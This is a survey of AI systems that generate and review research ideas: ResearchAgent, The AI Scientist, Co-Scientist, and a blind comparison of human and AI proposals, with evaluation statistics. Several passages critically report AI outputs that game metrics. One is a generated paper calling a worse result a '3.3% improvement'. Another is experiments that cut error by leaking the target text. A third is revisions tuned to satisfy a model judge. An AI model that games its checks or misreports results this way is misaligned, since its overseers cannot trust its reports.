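Related papers and entities both helped, but the papers helped more. Random entities did surprisingly well, producing about a third of the gain from chosen ones for problems and more than two thirds for experiments. Baek and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 can ignore irrelevant material while sometimes finding something useful in it. Unrelated concepts may also lead a model to rate a proposal as more original, as random inspirations did in MOOSE. The exact way of choosing entities seems to matter little, since picking the ones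 closest in meaning to the starting papers gave almost the same scores as the formula.

Extra reading helped some language models but not others. GPT-3.5's problems scored 3.56 with only the core paper and 3.58 with the full system, and Mixtral's score fell slightly. Baek and colleagues think that weaker models may be unable to reason about how complex concepts in different papers relate, an ability they associate with larger models. But size alone cannot explain the difference, because Llama 3, with only 8 billion parameters, improved by 0.42, more than GPT-4's 0.32.

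The researchers also had GPT-4 compare ResearchAgent with SciMON and with Yang and colleagues' system. ResearchAgent's largest leads over SciMON were in significance (4.81 against 4.15) and relevance (4.88 against 4.37). The two scored nearly the same on feasibility (4.05 against 3.98). The comparison is not quite fair, because SciMON writes an idea in a sentence or two, while ResearchAgent has room to explain why its problem matters.

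To test the reviewing agents, Baek and colleagues measured scores after different numbers of revisions. The scores rose at first and levelled off after three rounds. Madaan and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with Self-Refine.

### Practice and examination

GPT-4 wrote the ideas, criticised them and scored the results. Baek and colleagues used the same prompts and score descriptions for both the criticism and the scoring. If the reproducibility feedback is that an idea needs more detail about the data, the generator adds some, and the final evaluation then applies the same criterion again. The score is likely to rise even if the data are wrong for the experiment. The early gains therefore show that the generator can meet these reviewers' criteria, but not that the ideas improved.

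It is also unclear why the scores levelled off. The reviewers may have run out of useful comments, or the scores may have been too close to the maximum of 5 to rise much further. The full system's final averages were between 4.18 and 4.52.

Baek and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgement by comparing it with that of the human raters. They measured agreement on scores with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two judges put the ideas in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation between GPT-4 and the humans was 0.64 for problems, 0.58 for methods and 0.49 for experiments. For the fifth of the ideas that two humans rated, the correlation between the humans was 0.83, 0.76 and 0.67. When the judges instead chose between two ideas, GPT-4 agreed with the humans at least as often as the humans agreed with one another, after correcting for chance.

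This is good agreement for such a subjective task, and it supports using GPT-4 for the comparison it was tested on. But the ideas came from three versions of the system that were given very different amounts of material to read, so some of the differences may have been easy to spot. Even if GPT-4 can identify a proposal written from a single abstract, it may be unable to judge whether the third revision is better than the second, which the revision loop requires. The revisions are also aimed at the judge's own criteria. A later section covers how revision can exploit a model judge.

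The human ratings are the best evidence in the paper. The raters had written the core papers and did not share GPT-4's preferences, yet they still favoured the version of the system given the most to read. They should be good at spotting a proposal that misunderstands their work, though they may also be generous to one that builds on it. Baek and colleagues mention three rounds of human evaluation with refinements in between, but they do not report human scores for each round of revision. The published human results compare versions of the system but do not include one without reviewers. The ratings therefore provide independent support for the reading material but not for the reviewing agents.

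The raters also saw no ideas written by people, so their scores cannot show how ResearchAgent compares with a researcher. Si and colleagues designed their much larger study that year partly because earlier evaluations were small and lacked good baselines. Nobody carried out any of the 150 ideas, and Baek and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are essential to find out whether the ideas are valid. They also acknowledge that the system may invent things or repeat existing research.

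### ResearchAgent as a baseline

Because Baek and colleagues released their code and described their prompts in full, other groups could test the system themselves. The most revealing test is in *Chain of Ideas* (2024), which presents a rival system that arranges earlier work in order of development before proposing the next step. The paper compares ResearchAgent, rebuilt with GPT-4o, with several other systems on 50 topics in artificial intelligence. One of them is plain retrieval, which gives the model some relevant papers and asks for an idea, without an entity store or reviewing agents.

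Ten researchers and three language models compared pairs of ideas. The team converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Ideas with more wins received higher ratings.

| Judge | ResearchAgent | Plain retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 980 | 1029 |
| GPT-4o | 995 | 950 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 983 | 936 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 998 | 938 |

All three models preferred ResearchAgent, while the humans preferred plain retrieval. A 49-point gap is modest, equivalent to winning about 57% of comparisons. GPT-4o and the humans disagreed most about significance, where GPT-4o put ResearchAgent 98 points ahead and the humans put it 63 points behind. On feasibility, GPT-4o and Claude agreed with the humans that plain retrieval was better. GPT-4o picked the same winner as the humans in 70.8% of comparisons overall, even though it reversed their preference between these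 two systems.

One would expect this result if revising ideas to score better with one model also made them score better with models in general. But the test cannot isolate the effect of the reviewing agents, because ResearchAgent also reads different material. The team had its own system to promote, and it gave ResearchAgent a topic, whereas Baek and colleagues would have given it a core paper. There were only ten human judges, so the difference could also be partly due to chance.

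*Deep Ideation* (2025) used a larger group of human judges, 54 researchers, who rated ideas for novelty and feasibility. ResearchAgent's ideas averaged 3.31 and ideas from accepted papers averaged 3.66, with similar gaps on both criteria. Accepted papers are a demanding standard because their ideas have already held up in experiments and passed peer review. The gap was 0.10 in general artificial intelligence and 0.48 in computer vision.

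*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) examined whether systems keep proposing similar ideas, which ratings of single ideas cannot show. Tang and Yang generated 219,655 ideas with five systems, including ResearchAgent, and five language models, starting each idea from five related papers. They then converted the ideas into vectors and measured the distances between them. ResearchAgent produced the most varied ideas of the five systems, with an average distance of 0.570, but papers written by humans in the same areas were further apart, at 0.599.

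ResearchAgent's ideas also stayed close to its starting papers, at an average distance of 0.313, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited those starting papers. Ideas from a single prompt with no ability to search averaged 0.265, so the extra reading helped somewhat. It did not help the system anticipate where research was going. ResearchAgent's ideas covered 23.4% of the keywords most common in the following year's papers, the lowest share of the five systems, compared with 33.1% for the single prompt.

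In October 2026, Liu and colleagues used ResearchAgent as a baseline for IdeaScientist, running it on three recent open models. On Qwen3.6-27B, a model judge scored its proposals 75.0 out of 100 for quality, about the same as most of the other open-source systems. ResearchAgent averaged 33.9 for novelty, and only 11.2 on how hard it would be to derive a proposal's central mechanism from earlier work in the same field. IdeaScientist scored 67.5 on that measure before any training. In a blind comparison on 50 papers, human annotators also preferred the trained IdeaScientist to ResearchAgent.

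One reason may be that ResearchAgent reads papers close to the core paper and adds the names of outside concepts, while IdeaScientist looks for full solutions to similar problems in other fields. When Liu and colleagues restricted IdeaScientist's search to the problem's own field, its same-field novelty fell from 67.0 to 36.3. In their stricter test, a model read closely related work, worked out its own solutions and then judged how far the proposal differed from them. On that test, searching other fields raised the score only from 33.5 to 35.7.

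## Automated papers, agent teams and idea tournaments, 2024 to 2026

ResearchAgent stops once it has written a proposal. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), released a few months later, describes a program that also does the research. It proposes an idea in machine learning, runs the experiments, writes a paper about the results and reviews the paper. The developers came from Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo, and from universities in Oxford and Vancouver. Because the experiments run entirely on a computer, such a system could in principle learn from how its earlier ideas turned out, which ResearchAgent and MOOSE could not do.

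### An archive of ideas

A run begins with a template that a person has prepared. It contains working code for a small experiment, such as training a tiny language model on Shakespeare, and one or two simple ideas for changing it. The program gives a language model the code and these ideas and asks for another. It adds the new idea to an archive, includes the whole archive in the next prompt, and repeats this until it has about fifty ideas. Lu and colleagues borrowed this approach from evolutionary computation, in which a program collects designs and repeatedly varies them. The archive should stop the model from repeating itself within a run, but separate runs, and even different models, often produced very similar ideas.

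The generator revises each idea up to three times and rates it from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. The prompt tells it to be cautious and realistic, but its ratings are generous. One template was about grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has mastered its training examples. Its seed idea had a novelty rating of 4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave its own first idea a 7 and its second an 8, although the second compared two standard training algorithms.

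The model then checks for earlier work in up to ten rounds of Semantic Scholar searches, seeing the abstracts of the top ten results each time. The prompt tells it to be a harsh critic and to reject an idea if any paper significantly overlaps with it. If it finds no such paper, the idea counts as novel, so a failed search can be mistaken for novelty. MOOSE's novelty critic had the same weakness. Across three templates, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 146 of 154 ideas novel. A later section covers ideas that this check wrongly let through.

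A coding assistant called Aider edits the template and runs up to five experiments in sequence. If the code fails, Aider receives the error message and has up to four attempts to fix the code. After each experiment, it writes notes on the results and plans the next one. The system then turns the notes into a paper, at a total cost of about $15. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the best papers of the four models, only 83 of the 154 ideas became papers.

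The full design adds each paper's review scores to the archive, giving the generator feedback on its earlier ideas. Lu and colleagues left this step out of their experiments and generated all the ideas first so that they could work on many at once. The average review score did not fall. Their results therefore do not test whether this feedback improves an agent's later ideas. If anything, the unchanged scores suggest that it would not have helped much.

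### A good result with the wrong explanation

Lu and colleagues closely examined one of the papers, which is about diffusion models. These models generate data by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. The paper's idea was to split the noise-removing network into two branches, one for the overall shape of the data and one for fine detail. The fine-detail branch would work on an enlarged version of the input. The idea generator rated this idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for both feasibility and novelty.

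The code contained a mistake. The fine-detail branch used only the first two numbers of the enlarged input, so in effect nothing had been enlarged. The network's error still fell by 12.8% on a set of points arranged in the shape of a dinosaur. Lu and colleagues suspect that the network improved because its two halves could specialise, as in a mixture-of-experts design. On another dataset the error rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which the paper reports as a "3.3% improvement". The automated review included a request for more detail about the enlargement step but did not identify the coding mistake.

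An experiment is much stronger feedback than a critic's opinion of a proposal, but it tests the code, which may not match the idea. A measurement can also improve for a bad reason. On the language-modelling template, a few ideas lowered the error by giving the model some of the text it was supposed to predict.

### The automated reviewer

The 2024 system's reviewer is GPT-4o, using the NeurIPS review form. It writes five reviews of a paper, reconsiders each one several times, and merges them into one verdict. Lu and colleagues tested it on 500 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022, and it agreed with the conference's decision on 70% of them. By comparison, two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers in a 2021 experiment agreed with each other on 73%.

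Since the conference rejected most of these papers, a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right 59% of the time. A fairer measure is balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [(1 − share of accepted papers it rejects) + (1 − share of rejected papers it accepts)]

The automated reviewer's own verdicts scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. When Lu and colleagues instead accepted every paper with an overall score of at least 6, the figure rose to 65%, close to the 66% for humans.

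The team rebuilt the reviewer with a newer model, o4-mini, for the version of the work published in *Nature* in March 2026, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They also addressed the concern that the model had seen the conference's decisions during training. Its balanced accuracy was 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data. Humans also scored 66%, but they made the opposite kind of mistakes.

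| | Human committees | Automated reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a paper that was accepted | 52% | 17% |
| Accepts a paper that was rejected | 17% | 52% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

This matters if the reviewer's job is to pick out the good papers from a large number of generated ones. Suppose a system writes 100 papers and ten deserve acceptance. At these error rates, the automated reviewer would accept about eight of the good papers and 47 of the bad ones, while human committees would accept about five good papers and 15 bad ones. A stricter threshold would let through fewer bad papers but also reject more good ones.

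Lu and colleagues also used the reviewer to measure progress. The papers' scores rose when the system ran on newer language models and when it had more computing power for experiments. This is encouraging, though the reviewer scores papers leniently.

### Searching a tree of experiments

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of the system, which no longer needs a human-written template. It starts from a broad topic and writes something like the abstract of a grant proposal. It can search the literature while drafting, so if it finds a paper that overlaps with its idea, it can revise the idea rather than just reject it.

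In the first version, each experiment built directly on the one before, so a poor early choice affected everything that followed. The second version keeps a tree of alternatives, in which each node holds a piece of experimental code, its results, any error messages and a model's comments. At each step the program picks several nodes to extend in parallel, trying to debug failed experiments and improve promising ones. A language model selects the promising ones based on the measurements, how training went, and the quality of the plots.

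This search has four stages: getting a basic prototype to work, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method to see which matter. The best node from each stage becomes the starting point for the next. A model that can read images also checks the plots, and a node whose plot lacks a legend goes back for debugging.

All this feedback helps the system carry out the idea it has already chosen. Yamada and colleagues describe no step in which disappointing results lead it to choose a different one.

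### Three papers at a workshop

Yamada and colleagues then submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' permission. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was about negative results and unexpected failures in deep learning. Its reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones.

One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's acceptance threshold, and the other two scored below it. The team withdrew all three after the reviews, as agreed beforehand, because researchers had not yet settled whether AI-generated papers belong in the scientific record.

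People selected heavily among the system's ideas and manuscripts, though they did not edit the papers. The system first produced about twenty ideas, then about twenty more after the team changed the prompt to encourage more practical topics. The team picked three of these ideas, had the system carry out each one several times, and submitted the best manuscript for each. This is best-of-n selection, with human experts judging first the ideas and then the finished papers. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to find out whether the system could get at least one paper through review, not how often it would.

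The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so three typical submissions would have produced about two acceptances. The team's own reviewers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

The successful paper was about whether a network can learn to handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as arithmetic expressions it has never seen. It tested penalising the network for large changes between its representations of one symbol and the next. This did not help, and the reviewers liked the clear negative result. But the team found in the code that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%. The test was supposed to measure performance on unseen expressions, so the overlap could have seriously affected the result.

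The paper was also unclear about which part of the network the penalty applied to. The penalty applied to the input representations, but the reviewer who gave the paper a 7 described it as applying to the network's hidden state. Passing peer review is better evidence than a high score for a proposal, but reviewers judge what a paper reports, and these reviewers could not see the problem in the data.

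### Simulated colleagues and ordered papers

Virtual Scientist, or VirSci, simulates a team of scientists who develop an idea together. One member can raise an objection that another would have missed. But if the same language model plays every member, they all have the same gaps in their knowledge, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an idea is good than agreement between real colleagues.

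Chain of Ideas, a rival to ResearchAgent, instead gives the generator earlier papers in the order their ideas developed. In the example of clinical trial summaries, a chain might begin with a paper in which a model rereads its summary, continue with one in which it asks questions about the summary, and end with one in which it answers with the summary hidden. This order suggests where the field is heading and what problem each step left unsolved.

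The order helps with finding the next step but helps less with connecting separate fields. For example, the link between Raynaud's syndrome and fish oil did not follow from any sequence of papers on Raynaud's.

### Co-Scientist

In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) combine several of these approaches in a general-purpose system from Google, which they tested mainly on biomedical problems. A scientist describes a research goal and any constraints, and the system works on it for hours or days. Its six specialised agents all use the Gemini model, with different prompts.

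| Agent | Task |
|---|---|
| Generation | Reads papers, simulates debates between experts and writes hypotheses |
| Reflection | Reviews hypotheses, searches for earlier work and checks assumptions one at a time |
| Ranking | Compares hypotheses in pairs and gives each a rating |
| Proximity | Measures how similar hypotheses are, to find duplicates and close competitors |
| Evolution | Writes new hypotheses by improving, combining or simplifying the best ones |
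| Meta-review | Looks for recurring criticisms and passes them to the other agents |

A seventh agent, the supervisor, divides computing power among the other six. For example, it can run the evolution agent more often if that agent's new hypotheses are doing better than the generation agent's.

In Self-Refine and ResearchAgent, a revised draft replaces the old one, even if the revision is worse. The evolution agent keeps the original and adds its new version to the tournament as a separate hypothesis, which has to win its own matches. A bad revision therefore wastes some computing power but does not replace a good idea.

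The meta-review agent is the closest thing Co-Scientist has to learning, though it does not change the model's parameters. It adds recurring criticisms to the reviewers' prompts so that all later reviews check for them. For example, if the goal is to find a drug for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system, 90% of reviews might include the criticism that a candidate cannot get from the blood into the brain. The generation agent uses these criticisms only selectively, because Gottweis and colleagues did not want it to write hypotheses that merely satisfy the reviewers.

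Scientists can also review hypotheses, change the goal or enter their own ideas in the tournament. In a project on leukaemia drugs, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours going through the results.

### How the tournament works

The ranking agent uses Elo ratings. When idea A meets idea B, their current ratings R<sub>A</sub> and R<sub>B</sub> give A an expected score between 0 and 1:

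E<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

After the match, A's rating changes according to how far the result differed from this expectation:

new R<sub>A</sub> = R<sub>A</sub> + K × (S<sub>A</sub> − E<sub>A</sub>)

S<sub>A</sub> is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K is the most points a rating can change in one match. Every hypothesis in Co-Scientist starts at 1200. Suppose a new hypothesis beats one rated 1400. The new hypothesis's expected score was 1 / (1 + 10<sup>0.5</sup>), or about 0.24. With K = 32, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and the loser drops by the same amount. If the favourite had won, each rating would have changed by only about 8 points.

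In each match, a language model compares two hypotheses. If they are highly rated, the ranking agent writes a debate of several turns on their novelty, correctness and testability before it picks a winner. Lower-rated hypotheses get a single quick comparison. The debates are slower, but they nearly eliminated a bias toward the hypothesis that came second in the prompt. When both hypotheses had high ratings, the agent also picked the correct one more often with a debate than with a quick comparison.

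Comparing two ideas is often easier than scoring one out of 5, and tournament ratings have no maximum. But every point an idea gains is lost by another, so a rating only measures success against the other ideas in the same tournament. An idea rated 1500 among weak competitors may be worse than one rated 1300 among strong ones.

### Do higher-rated ideas turn out to be right?

To find out whether the ratings track correctness, Gottweis and colleagues tested Co-Scientist on GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry with known answers. They gave the system each question as a research goal, and it produced and ranked many answers. The researchers grouped the answers by rating, in bands of 50 points, and measured how many in each band were correct.

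Co-Scientist's higher-rated answers were more often correct. To measure how difficult the questions in each rating band were, the team also had Gemini 2.0 answer each question 32 times without the rest of the system. Co-Scientist's top-rated answer to each question was correct 78.4% of the time.

This shows that the tournament can recognise good answers to hard questions, but experts already know those answers. For a test closer to research, the team collected 200 recent biology papers and asked the system to arrive at their hypotheses without access to the papers. The team used both sets of problems to measure what individual agents contribute.

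| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection agent can search | Novelty score for published ideas, out of 10 | 6.14 | 2.38 |
| Evolution agent improves answers | Correct top answers on GPQA | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| Evolution agent improves hypotheses | Quality of the best one for recent papers, out of 10 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Meta-review agent guides reviews | Telling right from wrong on GPQA | 0.629 | 0.634 |
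| Meta-review agent guides reviews | Telling right from wrong for recent papers | 0.521 | 0.597 |

The most striking change was in the novelty scores. The reflection agent rated already published ideas as very likely to be new when it had no search tool, but recognised most of them as old when it had one. The test was easy in one respect, because the search could find the paper an idea came from. It is harder to find earlier work that describes the same idea in different words.

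The evidence for evolution is weaker. The 95% confidence interval for the gain on GPQA runs from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 11. The estimate also covers only 134 of the 150 questions, because it excludes those on which the judge did not rank an evolved answer first.

In the last two rows, the number is the probability that a review scores a correct answer higher than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. On the recent papers, ordinary reviews were barely above chance, and reviews with guidance were only somewhat better. Judging real hypotheses seems much harder than judging answers to even very difficult exam questions.

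Gottweis and colleagues also tracked how ratings changed during runs on 203 research goals. The best hypotheses from later in each run were rated higher than those from earlier, and the improvement had not levelled off by the end. However, the ratings are not an independent measure of Co-Scientist's progress, because the tournament that produces them also picks which hypotheses the evolution agent works on. Gottweis and colleagues note that the ratings come from automatic evaluation, not an independent ground truth.

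Human experts gave Co-Scientist a smaller lead. On 11 goals, they ranked its output against that of three language models, without knowing which was which. Its average rank was 2.36, the best of the four but close to the 2.5 that each would average if all were equally good. Its hypotheses scored 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. A later section describes the results of laboratory tests of some of its hypotheses.

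When the paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) opened the system to individual researchers through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation.

### Systems of 2026

Newer systems have reused many of these parts. *EvoSci* (2026) takes ten research topics from the first AI Scientist. Simulated reviewers assess its ideas and a meta-reviewer merges their reviews, while a five-round tournament ranks the ideas. Borrowing research topics and judges from earlier systems makes comparison easier but also passes on the judges' biases.

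*EvoScientist* (2026) compares a new multi-agent system with several others, including VirSci and AI Scientist-v2. Three annotators with PhD-level knowledge compared the new system's ideas with those of AI Scientist-v2 on four criteria. Averaged over the criteria, they preferred EvoScientist in 55% of comparisons and AI Scientist-v2 in 21%, and called the rest ties. Gemini 3 Flash, also used as a judge, gave almost the same result, with 52.5% and 23%. In the Chain of Ideas comparison, however, the model and human judges disagreed about whether ResearchAgent was better than plain retrieval, so agreement on one pair of systems may not carry over to another.

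### Four kinds of feedback

These designs differ most in the feedback they give the generator. The fictional idea from the first section, in which a model rereads its summary of a clinical trial and corrects the numbers, could receive any of four kinds.

| Feedback | Example | Where the generator gets it |
|---|---|---|
| A score | "Novelty: 2 out of 5" | The AI Scientist's archive |
| A comment | "The model may confirm its own mistakes" | ResearchAgent, Co-Scientist |
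| A rival idea | A proposal to turn each number into a question | Co-Scientist's evolution agent |
| An experimental result | "Rereading fixed 9 of 60 wrong numbers" | AI Scientist-v2's tree of experiments |

A score is enough to choose between ideas, but a correct comment from a critic also shows the generator what to change. A rival idea offers both a criticism and a possible solution, and the generator can take the best part of it. Over time, though, the whole pool may fill with variations on a few early winners. Co-Scientist tries to counter this by looking for duplicates and sometimes telling the evolution agent to move away from existing hypotheses.

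Experimental results are the only feedback containing information that was not already in the papers or the model, but they are also the slowest and most expensive to get. AI Scientist-v2 allows up to an hour for each node in its search tree, which is enough to run a small program but not to grow cells or treat patients. Co-Scientist's agents therefore work without new experimental results, and Gottweis and colleagues leave a direct connection to automated laboratories for the future. *Nature* published a paper on Robin, another multi-agent system, on the same day as the Co-Scientist paper. According to Nature Asia (2026), Robin suggested follow-up studies of how possible treatments work, and these studies identified new potential drug targets.

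## Blind comparison with human experts, 2024

Most tests of idea-generating agents compare one AI system with another, or with ideas from published papers. Si and colleagues compared people and an agent at the same stage. They paid researchers to write new proposals, and other researchers reviewed these alongside a language model's proposals without knowing which were which. The study, which took a year and was released in September 2024, found that reviewers on average rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts'.

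### The design

Every proposal was for a new prompting method, a way of wording or sequencing a language model's instructions to get better answers. Some prompting methods have been very influential. Testing one takes little computing hardware, so researchers could carry out the ideas later. The seven topics were social bias, coding, safety, working in many languages, factual accuracy, mathematics and expressing uncertainty.

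Each writer picked one of the seven topics, and the team matched every human idea with an AI idea on the same topic. Otherwise, reviewers might have favored one side because they preferred its topics.

Si and colleagues recruited participants through online groups for NLP researchers and at conferences, and accepted only applicants with at least one paper at a major AI venue. Of the 104 participants, 49 wrote ideas and 79 reviewed them, including 24 who did both. Most were PhD students, and the median writer had ten papers and 125 citations, so "expert" mostly means an active researcher early in their career.

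Writers had ten days to produce one idea and received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the five best. They spent 5.5 hours on average. Reviewers received $25 per review and spent about half an hour on each. Two to four people reviewed each idea, and nobody reviewed their own. Of the 298 reviews, 80 linked to existing papers to explain why an idea was not new.

Writing style could have revealed which ideas came from the AI. The human experts and the AI therefore used the same template and sample proposal, and a language model then edited all the proposals into the same style. The model was told to change only wording and formatting, not content, and Si checked every human proposal for lost material. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the edited AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The editing would not have removed the AI proposals'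 extra length, however.

Reviewers scored 49 ideas from each of three groups:

- **Human ideas**, written by the recruited researchers.
- **AI ideas**, which the agent's own judge had ranked highest.
- **Reranked AI ideas**, which Si had picked by hand from the same agent's output.

Only about a third of the ideas Si picked were also among the agent's top choices. Before the study, Si expected the AI ideas to do better than the human ones, while the other two researchers expected no difference.

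### The agent

The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was simple by design. It generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic. Each prompt included sample ideas summarised from real papers and the titles of the ideas generated so far, with an instruction not to repeat them. Half of the prompts also included the titles and abstracts of ten retrieved papers, chosen at random from the best 20. The agent then removed near-duplicates, expanded the remaining ideas into full proposals, and discarded proposals that matched a retrieved paper, contradicted themselves or needed too many resources. This last check removed only about 1% of the proposals.

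To rank the rest, the team needed a judge. They had no large collection of proposals of known quality to test one on, so they used 1,200 papers about language models submitted to ICLR in 2024, rewritten as proposals. Language models predicted the papers' review scores poorly, but did better when shown one accepted and one rejected paper and asked which had been accepted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered correctly 71.4% of the time and GPT-4o 61.1%.

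The agent's tournament compared proposals in pairs, matching those with similar records. On the ICLR papers, five rounds best separated good papers from bad ones. The ten papers it ranked highest had an average review score of 6.42, and the ten it ranked lowest averaged 4.69.

The agent never revised an idea in response to its judge, so the study tests mass generation and selection, but not the cycles of criticism and revision in ResearchAgent or Co-Scientist.

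### The scores

Reviewers scored each quality from 1 to 10.

| Quality | Human ideas | AI ideas | Reranked AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

On the review form, a novelty score of 5 meant an idea differed from existing work but not enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant it probably differed enough. The average AI idea scored between the two. None of the groups did well on the overall score, where a 5 meant an idea was just below the standard for a major conference.

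The novelty scores varied a lot within each group, so the gap of 0.80 could have been luck. To check, Si and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by the uncertainty in that difference:

t = (x̄<sub>1</sub> − x̄<sub>2</sub>) / √(s<sub>1</sub>²/n<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>²/n<sub>2</sub>)

Here x̄ is a group's average, s is its standard deviation and n is its number of reviews. For novelty, t = (5.64 − 4.84) / √(1.76²/109 + 1.79²/119), which is about 3.4. If the two groups were equal, a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time. That figure includes a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter as the number of comparisons grows.

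This test treats every review as independent, but reviews of the same idea are not, nor are reviews by the same person, who may be lenient with every idea. The team therefore repeated the analysis in several ways. In the table, p is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.

| What counts as one data point | Novelty gap, AI minus human | p |
|---|---|---|
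| Each review | 0.80 | below 0.01 |
| Each idea, averaging its reviews | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Each reviewer, comparing their own scores for the two groups | 0.94 | below 0.01 |
| Each review, adjusted for topic, reviewer and idea | 0.76 | 0.02 |

The last row comes from a mixed-effects model, which treats each score as a sum:

score = human average + effect of group + topic + reviewer + idea + remaining noise

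In this model, the estimated variance in novelty scores between reviewers was about twice the variance between ideas (0.80 against 0.41). For the overall score, it was about four times as large. An idea's score therefore depended more on the reviewer than on the idea.

The novelty gap was significant under all four treatments, and the excitement gap was significant under three. The AI ideas scored about 0.3 lower for feasibility, but this difference was never significant, so the study does not establish that they were less practical. The agent's own picks never scored significantly higher overall, but the reranked ideas did under two treatments.

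In written comments, reviewers criticised AI ideas for vague methods, unsuitable datasets and missing baselines. One proposal required further training of a 176-billion-parameter model, despite instructions to keep ideas feasible. Human ideas tended to stay closer to existing methods and common problems, and some reviewers said a human idea would probably work but was not groundbreaking.

"Linguistic Pivot Constellation", an idea for helping models with less common languages, received an average overall score of 6.7, though one reviewer could not tell how to calculate the weighted sum in its central step. A plainer idea on the same topic, which used long passages of context to help with translation, averaged 4.

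### Four thousand ideas, two hundred distinct

Si and colleagues found problems with both the variety of the generated ideas and the quality of the judge. Generating many ideas and keeping the best should work well if both are good.

An idea counted as a duplicate if its cosine similarity, a measure SciMON also used, to any earlier idea on the topic was above 0.8. Of the 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct. As the agent generated more ideas, a smaller share of them were distinct from earlier ones, and the number of distinct ideas levelled off.

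The true number of distinct ideas may be even lower than 200. "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting" and "Quantum Superposition Prompting" counted as different ideas because their similarity was 0.77, although both use an analogy to quantum physics to ask the model to consider several answers at once. "Fractal Uncertainty Decomposition" and "Semantic Fractal Decomposition" scored 0.81 and counted as duplicates.

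### Model judges against experts

The team also tested whether model judges agreed with the human reviewers. They asked each model judge to separate the ideas in the top quarter by average review score from those in the bottom quarter. For comparison, the table includes how well one half of the human reviewers agreed with the other half.

| Judge | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Other human reviewers | 56.1% |
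| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, comparing pairs | 53.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scoring directly | 51.7% |
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, scoring directly | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, comparing pairs | 45.0% |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer | 43.3% |

The gap between the best model and the humans was only 2.8 percentage points, or about two ideas, since the test used at most 74. But the models had an easier target, because the team compared them with the average of all of an idea's reviewers, which is less noisy than the average of half the reviewers used for the humans. It is clearer that none of the model judges did much better than guessing. The agent's judge had picked the accepted ICLR paper 71.4% of the time, but that accuracy mostly did not carry over to untested ideas.

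A simple calculation suggests that the judge was a bigger problem than the duplicates. It assumes that the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and that a judge's scores have a correlation of r with quality. The judge's top choice out of n ideas will then be, on average, r × m<sub>n</sub> standard deviations better than a typical idea, where m<sub>n</sub> is the expected maximum of n random draws. For 200 ideas m<sub>n</sub> is about 2.7, and for 4,000 it is about 3.6. With r = 0.3, going from 200 distinct ideas to 4,000 would raise the gain only from 0.8 to 1.1. A perfect judge could achieve slightly more than 1.1 with five ideas.

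Newer judges have done better, though the results vary. Liu and colleagues compared model judges with two experts on 50 proposals. The experts' scores had a correlation of 0.56 with each other, and the top three judges' scores had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. Liu and colleagues conclude that model judges are a reasonable substitute for experts. However, an average is easier to match than one person's scores. If any two experts correlate at r, another expert should correlate with the average of k experts at about

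r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

With r = 0.56 and k = 2, the formula gives 0.63, so the models were still a little worse than a third expert would have been. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, three PhD students scored 20 ideas for quality, and their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.50. By the same formula, a fourth student's scores should have a correlation of about 0.61 with the average of the other three, but the model judge's scores had a correlation of only 0.31.

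A larger test, *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), collected more than 6,000 blind comparisons of AI ideas from 105 computer scientists. The best of 14 model judges agreed with the scientists on overall quality 72.6% of the time, and most agreed less than 70% of the time. The models had particular trouble judging feasibility.

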